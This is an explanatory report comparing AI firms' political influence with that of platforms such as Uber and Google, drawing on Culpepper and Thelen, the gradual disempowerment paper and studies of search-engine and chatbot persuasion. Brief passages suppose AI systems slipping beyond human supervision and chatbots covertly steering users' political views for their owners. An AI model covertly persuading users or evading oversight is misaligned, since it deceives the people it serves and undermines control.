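# How the political power of AI firms differs from that of the big technology platforms

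## How technology platforms gained political influence

During the 2010s a few American technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Uber, used their commercial success to gain influence over the laws that applied to them. Political scientists call them platform firms because each controls how large numbers of people reach goods, services or information. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have since become rich and politically active too, and people trying to predict what these newer companies will achieve often reason from the platforms' record. How useful that record is depends on how the platforms gained their influence, which is less settled than people who make the comparison tend to assume.

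### Lobbyists, investment and users

Scholars of business and politics long distinguished two kinds of corporate power. Instrumental power is influence that a company gains by deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations and advertising. Structural power is influence that a company has without such action, because officials fear losing the investment, jobs or growth it brings and so avoid rules that might drive it away. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the "punishing recoil mechanism". It can work without the recoil ever happening, because politicians act on the expectation of it.

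Structural power varies considerably between companies. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2020), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, discusses the example of Hungary, which built its growth on foreign investment, above all by German carmakers. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government taxed foreign banks heavily but kept making deals with manufacturers. Hungary's growth depended on carmakers such as BMW and not on foreign banks such as Bayerische Landesbank, though both are big German companies.

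Neither lobbying nor the threat of disinvestment seemed to explain the political influence of the largest platforms. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) accepted that these companies lobbied. Internet firms spent $50 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, a threefold increase since 2009, and Amazon's own spending rose from $2.5 million to roughly $13 million in five years. But Culpepper and Thelen thought the companies already had a political advantage before they lobbied. The threat of disinvestment did not explain that advantage either, because Google and Facebook employed relatively few people and nobody expected them to stop investing in their own products over an unfavorable regulation. Politicians instead feared the reaction of the people who used the products, and Culpepper and Thelen called the resulting deference "platform power."

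Technology platforms gain political influence in steps. A company first grows large, though not necessarily into a monopoly, and its customers come to rely on its service in their daily lives. Elected officials see this and expect voters to blame them if they make the service more expensive or less convenient. So they leave it alone or write rules the company can accept, and the company may have to do very little to bring this about.

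People both liked and depended on the large technology platforms, which gave the platforms political influence that size alone would not have produced. Households also depend on their electricity supplier, but they resent this and want the state to keep prices down, so regulating the supplier wins votes. Lego's customers love the company but could manage without it. In 2018, the large platforms took five of the top six places in YouGov's global brand ranking. In a Pew survey that year, 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even at some cost to free expression, while only 39% wanted the government to do so, even though false stories had spread through those companies' services during the 2016 presidential election.

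### When users stop protecting the company

Culpepper and Thelen expect such an alliance to break when an issue sets users' interests directly against the company's, or when an event leads people to think as citizens concerned for society at large rather than as consumers looking for a good deal. The idea has some experimental support. In a study in Japan by Naoi and Kume, prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the same person can hold both outlooks and that a campaign can make either one more prominent.

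Privacy has done the most damage. In 2013 the European Parliament was drafting the law that became the General Data Protection Regulation, with heavy lobbying from companies and hardly any public interest. Then Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through Google, Facebook, Apple and others. Press coverage of internet privacy jumped, and the Parliament strengthened the law considerably. Facebook went through something similar in 2018, when the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. California passed a sweeping privacy law within a week of its drafting. (Public goodwill towards the platforms has fallen further since.)

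Uber's opponents in Denmark campaigned on tax and the welfare state, and the company was defeated without any scandal about its users' data. Taxi companies drew attention to possible tax evasion by Uber's drivers. The country's largest union paid for comic videos in which "Poul Uberman" praises the service until colleagues, or his mother-in-law in a nursing home, point out what it does to the welfare state. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. The unions got Danes who liked cheap rides to weigh the matter as taxpayers.

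A platform's influence through its users depends on two further conditions. First, the users have to vote where the decision is made. Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, was popular and very large, but most of its customers lived outside New York City when the city moved to restrict it. A coalition of hotel unions, tenants and housing advocates therefore faced no comparable bloc of local voters. Second, the decision has to rest with someone who fears voters. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free but restricted internet service, and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator in support. The regulator complained that the company was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against it. Culpepper and Thelen therefore expect courts and competition authorities to do more lasting damage to platforms than legislatures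 will.

### Uber, its riders and Proposition 22

Uber's expansion in the United States shows how a platform can turn its users into political support, though other factors also played a part. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018), call the pattern "disruptive regulation". A new company ignores the existing rules and gets away with it, instead of asking for their repeal, and the fight over new rules comes afterwards. Uber typically began operating in a city without permission, arguing that it was a technology company and that taxi law did not apply. Subsidised fares brought in riders quickly. By the time a city tried to act, many of its residents had the app, and Uber could add a button that let them send a protest to the city government with one tap.

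Culpepper and Thelen drew on selected cases of platforms' political influence, which they said was too recent a phenomenon to test systematically. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) has since compared US states from 2012 to 2019, recording where ride-hailing companies asked users to petition the state government and what the state then did. States where the companies mobilised users were more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing, but they also adopted stricter rules to protect passengers. The study counted four such rules, all of which the companies opposed: higher insurance, fingerprinting of drivers, commercial licences and regular vehicle inspections. By that count, regulation was over 75% stricter than in similar states where the companies had not mobilised users. Ordinary lobbying was also associated with legalisation, but with weaker safety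 rules.

One likely reason is that riders told legislators they wanted Uber rides to be both legal and safe. The link with stricter rules appeared only where users could edit the message to their legislators before sending it. Wen and colleagues make no causal claim, because companies choose where to campaign and the statistical correction for that choice relies on protests by Airbnb hosts, which may not be entirely independent of the outcome. Still, the pattern fits the theory's logic that users support a company only on the points where they agree with it. Uber seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because its petitions peaked in 2015 and then declined while its number of lobbyists kept growing.

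Uber is also an awkward example of influence without lobbying, because in 2016 it had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states. Uber and its smaller rival Lyft together employed more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined.

The largest fight was in California, where the companies first lost in the legislature. In September 2019 the state enacted Assembly Bill 5, which made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, and ride-hailing companies got no exemption. If platform power consists in officials' deference, it had failed at this point. But Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash had each already set aside $30 million for a ballot initiative, which lets Californians vote a law into force without the legislature's approval. The resulting measure, Proposition 22, defined app-based drivers as contractors and gave them limited benefits.

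Six weeks before the November 2020 vote, just 39% of likely voters supported Proposition 22 and 25% were undecided, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020). The companies sent customers and drivers a stream of messages inside their apps. Uber drivers at times could not pick up a passenger until they had tapped "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK", according to the local news site LAist. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22* (2020) reports that the campaign for the measure raised $205 million, while its opponents raised $19 million, mostly from trade unions. The measure passed with 58.6% of the vote, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024 after several years of litigation.

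During the campaign, Kathleen Thelen described it in an interview with the political science site Good Authority as a case of a company enlisting its users as political allies. That was partly right, but the campaign also involved instrumental power, as the most expensive ballot campaign in American history up to then, and structural power, because Uber and Lyft threatened to leave the state or cut jobs if they lost. The threat was easy to believe because a court had already ordered them to reclassify their drivers unless the measure passed.

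The county results suggest that riders' loyalty alone does not explain the vote. Support reached 70% in rural counties such as Shasta and Glenn, far from the apps' main markets, but was 55% in Los Angeles County. San Francisco, where Uber had its headquarters, voted 60% against. County totals cannot show how individual riders voted, but people who seldom used the apps must have supplied a good part of the majority. The pollster Mark DiCamillo thought that the wording mattered, because undecided voters usually vote "no" to keep things as they are, and here a "yes" did that. Some voters may also have misunderstood the measure. In a preliminary survey, 40% of those who voted yes said they were ensuring that drivers earned a livable wage, although the measure's benefits were weaker than those that employees already had under state law.

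Thelen's interview adds a reason to be cautious about generalising from the American experience. US regulation is fragmented among many jurisdictions, unions are weak, and competition law has tended to favour companies that offer low prices. Investors were also willing to cover years of losses while a company grew and fought its cases in court. Uber had all of these advantages in California but far fewer in Denmark.

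### Quiet politics

Ballot campaigns are unusual, and most business lobbying gets little public attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examined corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide who controls a country's largest companies, but hardly any voters follow them. Managers generally got the rules they wanted because they had the capacity to lobby and because legislators deferred to them, assuming that they understood the subject. Campaign donations played little part. In the Dutch case, recounted in a review titled *Quiet politics* (2011), managers dominated a committee on takeover rules. The committee seemed a failure to those who had hoped for change, but the managers succeeded in keeping their defences against hostile bids.

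The issue's low salience protected them. Voters barely noticed it and did not let it affect their vote. Culpepper sums up the finding in the book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Politicians have a reason to follow public opinion only when they believe the public is paying attention, and a lobbyist's expertise then counts for less. Executive pay is the standard example of a high-salience issue. It is easy to understand and makes people angry, and Swiss business lost a popular vote on it despite being united.

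Platforms are a partial exception to the rule that public attention hurts business. Uber, for example, invited attention by putting a protest button in its app. Culpepper and Thelen argue that a platform can withstand a public fight, and may even want one, as long as the public takes part as satisfied customers. Attention is dangerous to a company when it comes with a grievance or a civic concern. Evidence from American states suggests that companies cannot easily rally their customers without risking this more dangerous attention, since the campaigns associated with legal status for Uber were also associated with tougher safety rules.

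Ten years after his book on quiet politics, Culpepper judged that quiet politics was still thriving but that its main players had changed. Business associations had weakened, and individual companies, especially the technology giants, had taken over much of their role. A government can play separate companies off against one another. When Britain imposed new structural rules on its large banks after the financial crisis, for example, each bank ended up fighting for itself.

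### Why so little money?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spend so little on American politics, given how much government decides. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the question still applied three decades later. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million and received some $134 billion in procurement contracts. The sugar industry's return was proportionally even larger, if one accepts an estimate that its contributions of $192,000 saved the sugar subsidy in a 1985 vote, which was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

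In an ordinary market, returns that high don't last, because other firms compete for them. But companies did not rush to make political donations. About 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had no political action committee, a fund that pools donations from a company's staff. Only 4% of committees' gifts to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit. Either hundreds of large firms were passing up easy profits, or donations bought much less than the sugar case implies.

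Ansolabehere and colleagues found little evidence that campaign donations buy votes in Congress. They reviewed nearly 40 studies, and in about three of every four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect to the one expected. They also analyzed House members' votes from 1978 to 1994, scoring each member from 0 to 100 by agreement with the US Chamber of Commerce. An extra $60,000 from corporate committees moved a member's score by at most 2 points, compared with more than 30 points for replacing a Democrat with a Republican. The effect of money disappeared when they compared each member only with his or her own record in other years, to account for donors' tendency to give to people who already agree with them.

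Their explanation is that most political giving is a form of consumption, more like donating to charity than investing. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, at an average of about $115 each. Top executives at twelve large corporations gave roughly $51 for every $100,000 they earned, almost the same share of income as the country as a whole. A working-paper version, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, reverses Tullock's question and asks why organised interests give at all.

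These figures predate super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Recorded votes are also among the most visible things legislators do, whereas the idea of quiet politics suggests looking for business influence earlier, in the drafting of bills and in proposals that never reach a vote. The finding therefore does not show that money is harmless, but it does mean that nobody can infer a company's influence from its spending. Proposition 22 does not contradict the finding, because the money there went into persuading voters about a single question, and no legislator's party or convictions could limit its effect.

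### AI firms, and when a difference matters

In this comparison, an AI firm is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are AI firms, while Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, are both AI firms and platform firms. Chipmakers and data-centre builders supply the industry but do not count as AI firms, even when their lobbying helps the industry.

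Platform companies and AI firms are hard to compare because some companies are both. When an official treats Google leniently, the reason may be its search engine, its advertising business or its AI models, and American lobbying disclosures do not divide a company's spending among its products. Google can also offer an AI model to people who already depend on its search engine, so its AI business may benefit from platform power that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to build for themselves. Platform companies also own parts of AI firms. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. An AI developer would itself become a platform firm, by Culpepper and Thelen's definition, if millions of people shopped or found information through its chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore give the clearest evidence of what is new about AI firms' political power, while Google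 and Meta are mixed cases.

Most differences between AI firms and platform firms have no political consequence. A difference is a disanalogy, meaning that it makes a conclusion drawn from the platforms unsafe for AI firms, only if it changes a step between having resources and getting a political result. For example, Uber sold car journeys and Airbnb sold stays in spare rooms, which makes no difference in the theory. But Uber's riders voted in the cities that regulated it, while Airbnb's guests mostly did not, so local officials had no reason to fear the guests. Similarly, greater wealth gives AI firms more political power only if the platforms were short of money at some step where more of it would have changed what officials or voters did.

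## Three views of how AI firms compare with the platforms

Writers disagree about whether the political power of AI firms differs from that of the big technology platforms and, if so, whether it is greater or smaller. Some see the same companies using the same methods and expect similar results. Others think AI could give the companies that make it a hold over governments that no platform ever had. Still others think AI firms are weaker than the platforms were, because voters distrust them and because they need more from governments. Hardly any of these writers set out to compare the two. Most were writing about monopoly, campaign money or the risk of a catastrophe, so this report partly infers their views on the comparison.

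### The same companies and the same methods

The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, made the fullest case for continuity between the platforms and AI firms in its report *Artificial Power* (2025), which starts with ownership. In early 2023, new companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked ready to displace the established ones. Two years later, AI Now counted only OpenAI and Anthropic from that group among the main players, alongside Microsoft, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Platform companies were backing both OpenAI and Anthropic.

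AI Now attributes this to how the technology improves. From about 2012, developers found that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and computing power. The big technology companies already had plenty of both and hired many of the people who knew how to use them. Newer companies have to rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those three profit from the demand for AI even while AI products lose money, so AI Now thinks they are best placed to gain in the long run. Newer companies also need a way to reach customers. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now took this as a sign that start-ups cannot reach enough people without infrastructure that the platforms control.

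AI Now also sees little new in how the companies behave. They offer AI as the solution to problems in schools, hospitals and government offices, much as vendors did with earlier automated systems for hiring and lending. They tell governments that regulation will hold back innovation and that America is in a race with China, and they use these arguments to seek subsidies, public contracts and tax exemptions. But AI Now calls their power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year when it wrote, and partly because courts had just found that Google held illegal monopolies.

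*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, gives a reason to expect AI firms to repeat the platforms' history. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve an industry instead of the public, is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to both platforms and AI.

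In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue the methods AI companies use to influence regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and the team combined their notes with research on how industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals had dealt with regulators. They identified 27 "mechanisms" in five groups. One covers direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political contributions, and another covers conflicts of interest, as when an official takes a job with a company they used to oversee. The other three cover pressure on other companies, ways of getting round the law, and efforts to shape public debate, for instance by paying for research or playing down risks.

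Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. The team drew 25 articles at random from a set that experts had collected and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025. They recorded 249 instances and found none in 11 of the Reuters articles. Efforts to shape the debate were the most common kind, followed by companies ignoring laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour or stretching their meaning. In 49 articles the team also found arguments that excused such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

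The counts are less reliable than they look. Working separately, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had no marks in common in 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The counts also depended heavily on who chose the articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those the experts had collected but only 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure whether any of these methods had changed a law. Their term "Big AI" includes Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia along with OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, so the study could hardly have found that AI firms behave differently from platforms. It is better evidence that the methods are old, since the team could describe much of what the AI industry does in terms that came from tobacco and oil.

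Interviews with specialists support this view. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. This resembles Culpepper's quiet politics, in which companies do best before an issue has reached the public.

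Firms can use similar methods without having similar power, because the methods do not always work. Uber, for example, won in California and lost in Denmark. OpenAI could copy Google's entire lobbying strategy and still achieve less if ChatGPT's users did not care what happened to OpenAI. Those who see AI firms' power as a continuation of platform power can reply that Google, Microsoft and Meta still have devoted users. That helps OpenAI and Anthropic only to the extent that their backers want the same laws as they do, and the backers are also their competitors.

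Capture is also a hard charge to disprove. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes businesses that themselves allege "regulatory capture" to stop a rule they dislike. If a strict law, a weak law and the absence of a law can each be a sign of capture, anyone who alleges it has to say first what an independent government would have done.

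### If governments stop needing their citizens

The most developed argument that AI firms could surpass the platforms in political power is about why governments serve the public at all. It comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about the risk that humanity will slowly lose influence over its own institutions without any AI system seizing power. Companies are one important part of its argument.

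Elections are the most familiar reason that some governments serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that states have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey most laws voluntarily. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed rulers to share power. States that wanted an educated workforce paid for schools, and states that wanted a motivated army drawn from the whole population had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

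It is hard to tell how much this dependence matters, because nobody has seen a modern state without it. The closest example is a "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and has little need to tax its people. Citizens who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

AI could put other countries in a similar position. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI systems could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. That share would shrink, governments would collect less tax from workers, and more and more of their revenue would come from AI profits. AI systems could also do much of the work of officials,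 police and soldiers, and could make surveillance good enough for governments to stop protests before they began. Elections might carry on as usual, but a government would lose much less by neglecting voters or cutting back their rights.

Companies would help this along for ordinary commercial reasons, even if no one planned the outcome. A business that profits from replacing workers with AI has an incentive to spend some of that profit persuading politicians and the public to allow more such replacement. If it succeeds, it has more profit to spend on persuasion.

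If this is right, AI firms would differ in an important way from the platforms, whose power lasts only as long as their users' goodwill. A company that supplied much of a government's revenue and did much of the government's work would not need goodwill. It would have extreme structural power, and would be more like an oil company in a country that depends on oil than like Uber in California.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that government, markets and culture cannot be relied on to keep one another in check, because the influence each has on the others works just as well for harmful ends. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to sway both governments and popular attitudes. They add that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people are better off, but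 they now depend on the government for their income, and the government no longer depends on their taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who describe gradual scenarios, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A government that held AI back while it still needed its workers might never reach the point where it could do without them. Kulveit and colleagues do give a reason to expect progress to continue, which is that a company or country that held back would lose ground to those that did not. It is unclear how strong that pressure is or whether an international agreement could relieve it.

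Votes may also count for more than the argument allows. Retired people supply little labour, yet politicians court them. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. Defenders of the argument would probably reply that Norway still needs its workers and that retired people live among others whom the state still needs, so neither case shows how much power elections give voters once a government needs hardly anybody. That may be true, but it leaves the central claim without a direct test.

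It is also unclear whether AI companies would be the ones to benefit in the end. Kulveit and colleagues think people, including owners, could lose control to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. They cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The argument therefore supports a period in which AI firms have more power than any platform had, but leaves open how long that period would last.

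### Company states and closing windows

Other arguments that AI firms have greater power do not depend on people becoming unnecessary. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks the most important divide over AI may be between public and private interests, more than between America and China or rich countries and poor ones. Chesterman (2025) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns* that machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. In 2021 the US government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. AI firms also have structural power as Lindblom understood it, because governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere.

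Chesterman compares today's technology companies to the East India Company in the early nineteenth century, when it controlled half of world trade and had its own army. He concedes that they lack economic and military power on that scale but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The comparison applies to platforms as much as to AI firms, so it does little to distinguish them. But the Company's history also suggests that a state can reclaim power from a company when it badly wants to. The British government took over the Company's Indian territories in 1858, though only after a very long time.

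Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has voiced similar fears. Fortune (2026) reported him saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". In an essay that January, he had warned of personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars and the political influence that would come with them. Amodei knows the industry well, but his warning that AI will make its owners powerful also implies that Anthropic's product is valuable, and investors may hear it that way.

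In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI, even if they came to want to. One is the growing influence of AI companies, which he expects to become richer and politically stronger. He thinks they will lobby against limits on AI development, as they already do against regulation, because their leaders rose partly through their belief in advanced AI and expect to gain enormously from it. The companies might also use their own AI systems to win over the public, which experiments on AI persuasion make at least conceivable. Barnett mentions one reported case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

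Most of this would be true of any rich industry, and the only new kind of influence is persuasion by a company's own AI. Barnett also rates company influence as reversible, unlike most of the developments on his list. He worries more about society's growing dependence on AI, which he thinks would be hard to undo and which company influence could make worse.

### More exposed than the platforms

The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks AI firms are in a weaker position than the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods they borrowed. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. Fairshake spent heavily against candidates who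 opposed cryptocurrency. In the 2024 elections, it spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, $10 million to defeat the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million to defeat Representative Jamaal Bowman. All three lost, which probably discouraged other politicians from opposing the industry.

Piper argues that this worked because most voters pay no attention to cryptocurrency, so a politician who gives in to the industry risks very little. But Americans are beginning to care strongly about AI, and Piper expects them to care more as it spreads through the economy. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored a bill to regulate AI, gained support in his race for Congress after Leading the Future attacked him. Piper calls the super PAC "a bet against AI's own importance", made by some of the people building the technology.

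This is Culpepper's point about salience, and it is awkward for AI firms because they raise money by telling investors that AI will transform nearly every kind of work. The more widely people believe this, the harder it becomes for the firms to get what they want unnoticed.

Uber, though, could invite public attention because it had satisfied riders. So the argument also depends on chatbot users not rallying to the companies that make chatbots. There is some reason to believe they won't. A rider who protested against a ban on Uber stood to lose cheap rides and usually had nothing to gain from the ban. An office worker may find a chatbot useful every day but fear that it will take their job, and so have reasons to want it both available and restricted.

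AI also threatens more groups that know how to defend themselves. Uber's main business opponents were taxi companies, and Airbnb's were hotels. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the interests that AI may upset. The paper accepts that the leading AI firms could gain great political influence, but treats capture by the AI industry as only one danger of a central AI regulator, which could also end up protecting lawyers or doctors from AI.

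Finally, AI firms need things that officials can refuse them. A data centre needs land, a great deal of electricity and usually a local permit, so a company cannot build one first and argue about permission afterwards, the way Uber did with its rides. Birhane and colleagues mention a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in which Meta presented data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. Meta would have had less reason to pay for it if local opinion did not matter. National governments also have leverage over the industry. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and that a handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced chips.

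Much AI policy, however, is made with little attention from voters. The European Union drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI models with the industry's participation, and critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. Few voters could have described the code. A failed super PAC shows that one way of spending money did not work on a subject people cared about, but it is much weaker evidence about technical standards, government contracts or the wording of exemptions. Piper's side can answer that public anger gives journalists and ambitious politicians a reason to look into such things, as happened with European data protection after Edward Snowden's revelations. Sometimes it does, but only for the few questions that become news.

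### Was the platforms' power real?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the premise that the big technology platforms are very powerful. ITIF's *The Tech Oligarchy That Isn't*, published in February 2025, is about the platforms, but if it is right, AI firms could match them and still not be very powerful. It cites an estimate by The Economist that the big technology companies together make up just over 3% of the US economy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune alone was equal to 1.5% of national output in 1937. ITIF also argues that companies that had captured the government would not have faced lawsuits and investigations from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

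ITIF has an interest in this conclusion. Its *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic among those that gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The funding does not make the argument wrong, but parts of the argument are weak for other reasons. The comparison with Rockefeller is loose because a personal fortune and a share of annual output are different quantities. More importantly, size is a poor measure of platform power.

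The lawsuits are better evidence, and AI Now also cites them as proof that the platforms can lose. But competition authorities brought them before judges, which is where Culpepper and Thelen expected platforms to do worst. A company can lose in court and still have the support of most legislators.

The heads of several technology companies attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. ITIF describes the executives as "supplicants" who had come to pay homage to the new president, while Chesterman describes Trump as raising "tech titans" above his own cabinet. Both readings fit the seating plan, and such scenes can settle little without evidence of what the companies asked for afterwards and how much of it they got.

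### Weak now, strong later

The predictions that AI firms will fall short of the platforms' political power and that they will surpass it could both come true, the first now and the second later. Piper is writing about companies that now need voters' tolerance, local permits and cooperation from the national government. Kulveit and colleagues are writing about a later time when governments would need the companies, or at least their technology, more than they needed most citizens.

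Barnett's paper suggests how the change might happen. Governments can track AI chips fairly easily while most of them are in a few large data centres, but the chips are spreading to more owners and countries. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Businesses, armies and households may also come to rely on AI, and each year of reliance makes restrictions more disruptive. Barnett sees no clear point of no return and thinks governments might realise only afterwards that they had passed it. Roughly the opposite happened with the platforms, which were most popular when they were growing fastest and lost public goodwill later, once they were established.

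AI firms' present weakness could also keep them from gaining power later. If public hostility leads to binding laws while governments are still more powerful than the firms, the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never develop. Barnett himself thinks that job losses or the misuse of AI could offset public support for further development. And if investors lost confidence in AI, as AI Now expected in 2025, some firms might fail before they become indispensable.

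The prediction that AI firms will have greater power is about the future, so evidence that they are weak today cannot refute it. Its supporters should therefore say what would count against it. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures, including workers' share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the extent of AI's role in drafting laws and lobbying. If workers' share stayed near 60% for many years while AI systems became much more capable, the argument about tax revenue would look doubtful.

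The view that AI firms act as the platforms did is easier to reconcile with the view that they are politically weak at present. Birhane and colleagues counted what companies do, while Piper wrote about what companies gained by it, so AI firms may well use the platforms' methods with less success.

### Where the views part

The three views disagree most clearly about persuasion. If AI firms can change many people's political opinions through their own products, they have a stronger political tool than Uber's protest button. Otherwise, or if people notice and resent the attempt, they are left with advertising and lobbying, as other companies are. Military and intelligence agencies' interest in AI might protect the firms from regulation because the state depends on them, or it might lead the state to bring them under its control. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the second outcome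 is a real possibility.

AI firms need chips, electricity and building permits, which gives officials a hold over them that they seldom had over companies whose main product was an app. But AI firms' building projects bring investment that politicians may be afraid to lose. The views also differ on wealth. Amodei and others expect enormous fortunes to bring enormous influence, but Ansolabehere and colleagues found that donations had little effect on how members of Congress voted. It is uncertain whether donations many times larger would change that.

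Piper's argument depends on voters caring enough about AI to punish candidates who take the industry's money, and the 2026 elections tested whether they do. The last disagreement is over legal results. On the continuity view, AI firms will get about as much of what they ask for as the platforms did. A fair count of what they get has to include the technical rules and exemptions that never became an election issue.

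## Whether AI firms could sway public opinion through their products

Anyone who saw the protest button in Uber's app knew what Uber wanted. The owner of a popular chatbot could try to influence users less visibly, by making it favour the owner's view whenever a user raised a particular subject. This would give AI firms a new kind of political power only if chatbots can change people's minds, their owners can choose which way, and users and outsiders either don't notice or can't stop it. Whether any firm has done this for political gain is a separate question. Researchers have studied persuasion far more than the other questions, so there is good evidence about what a chatbot can do in one conversation and very little about what owners have done or intended.

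### What the platforms could do

The big technology platforms raised similar fears, and experiments on them give a baseline for comparison. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message urging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no message, while the message without faces made no difference to turnout.

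Bond and colleagues, two of whom worked at Facebook, estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, and *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) again reported a rise in turnout. Facebook did not try to change whom people voted for in either experiment. But a company could help a party by showing such a message only to that party's likely supporters, without arguing for anything.

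Search engines seemed able to influence which candidate people prefer. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) describes five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. It reports that biased search rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that participants showed no awareness of it.

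The 20% figure is the increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured side, not the share of voters who switch. In a later experiment, reported in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) asked people without strong beliefs about AI to research it on a mock search engine. Among the 246 who got slanted results, the number choosing the favoured view rose from 124 to 155. That is 25% more people, but a shift of only about 13 percentage points. The participants had no firm opinion beforehand and answered immediately after searching, so the effect on an ordinary voter weeks later would probably be smaller.

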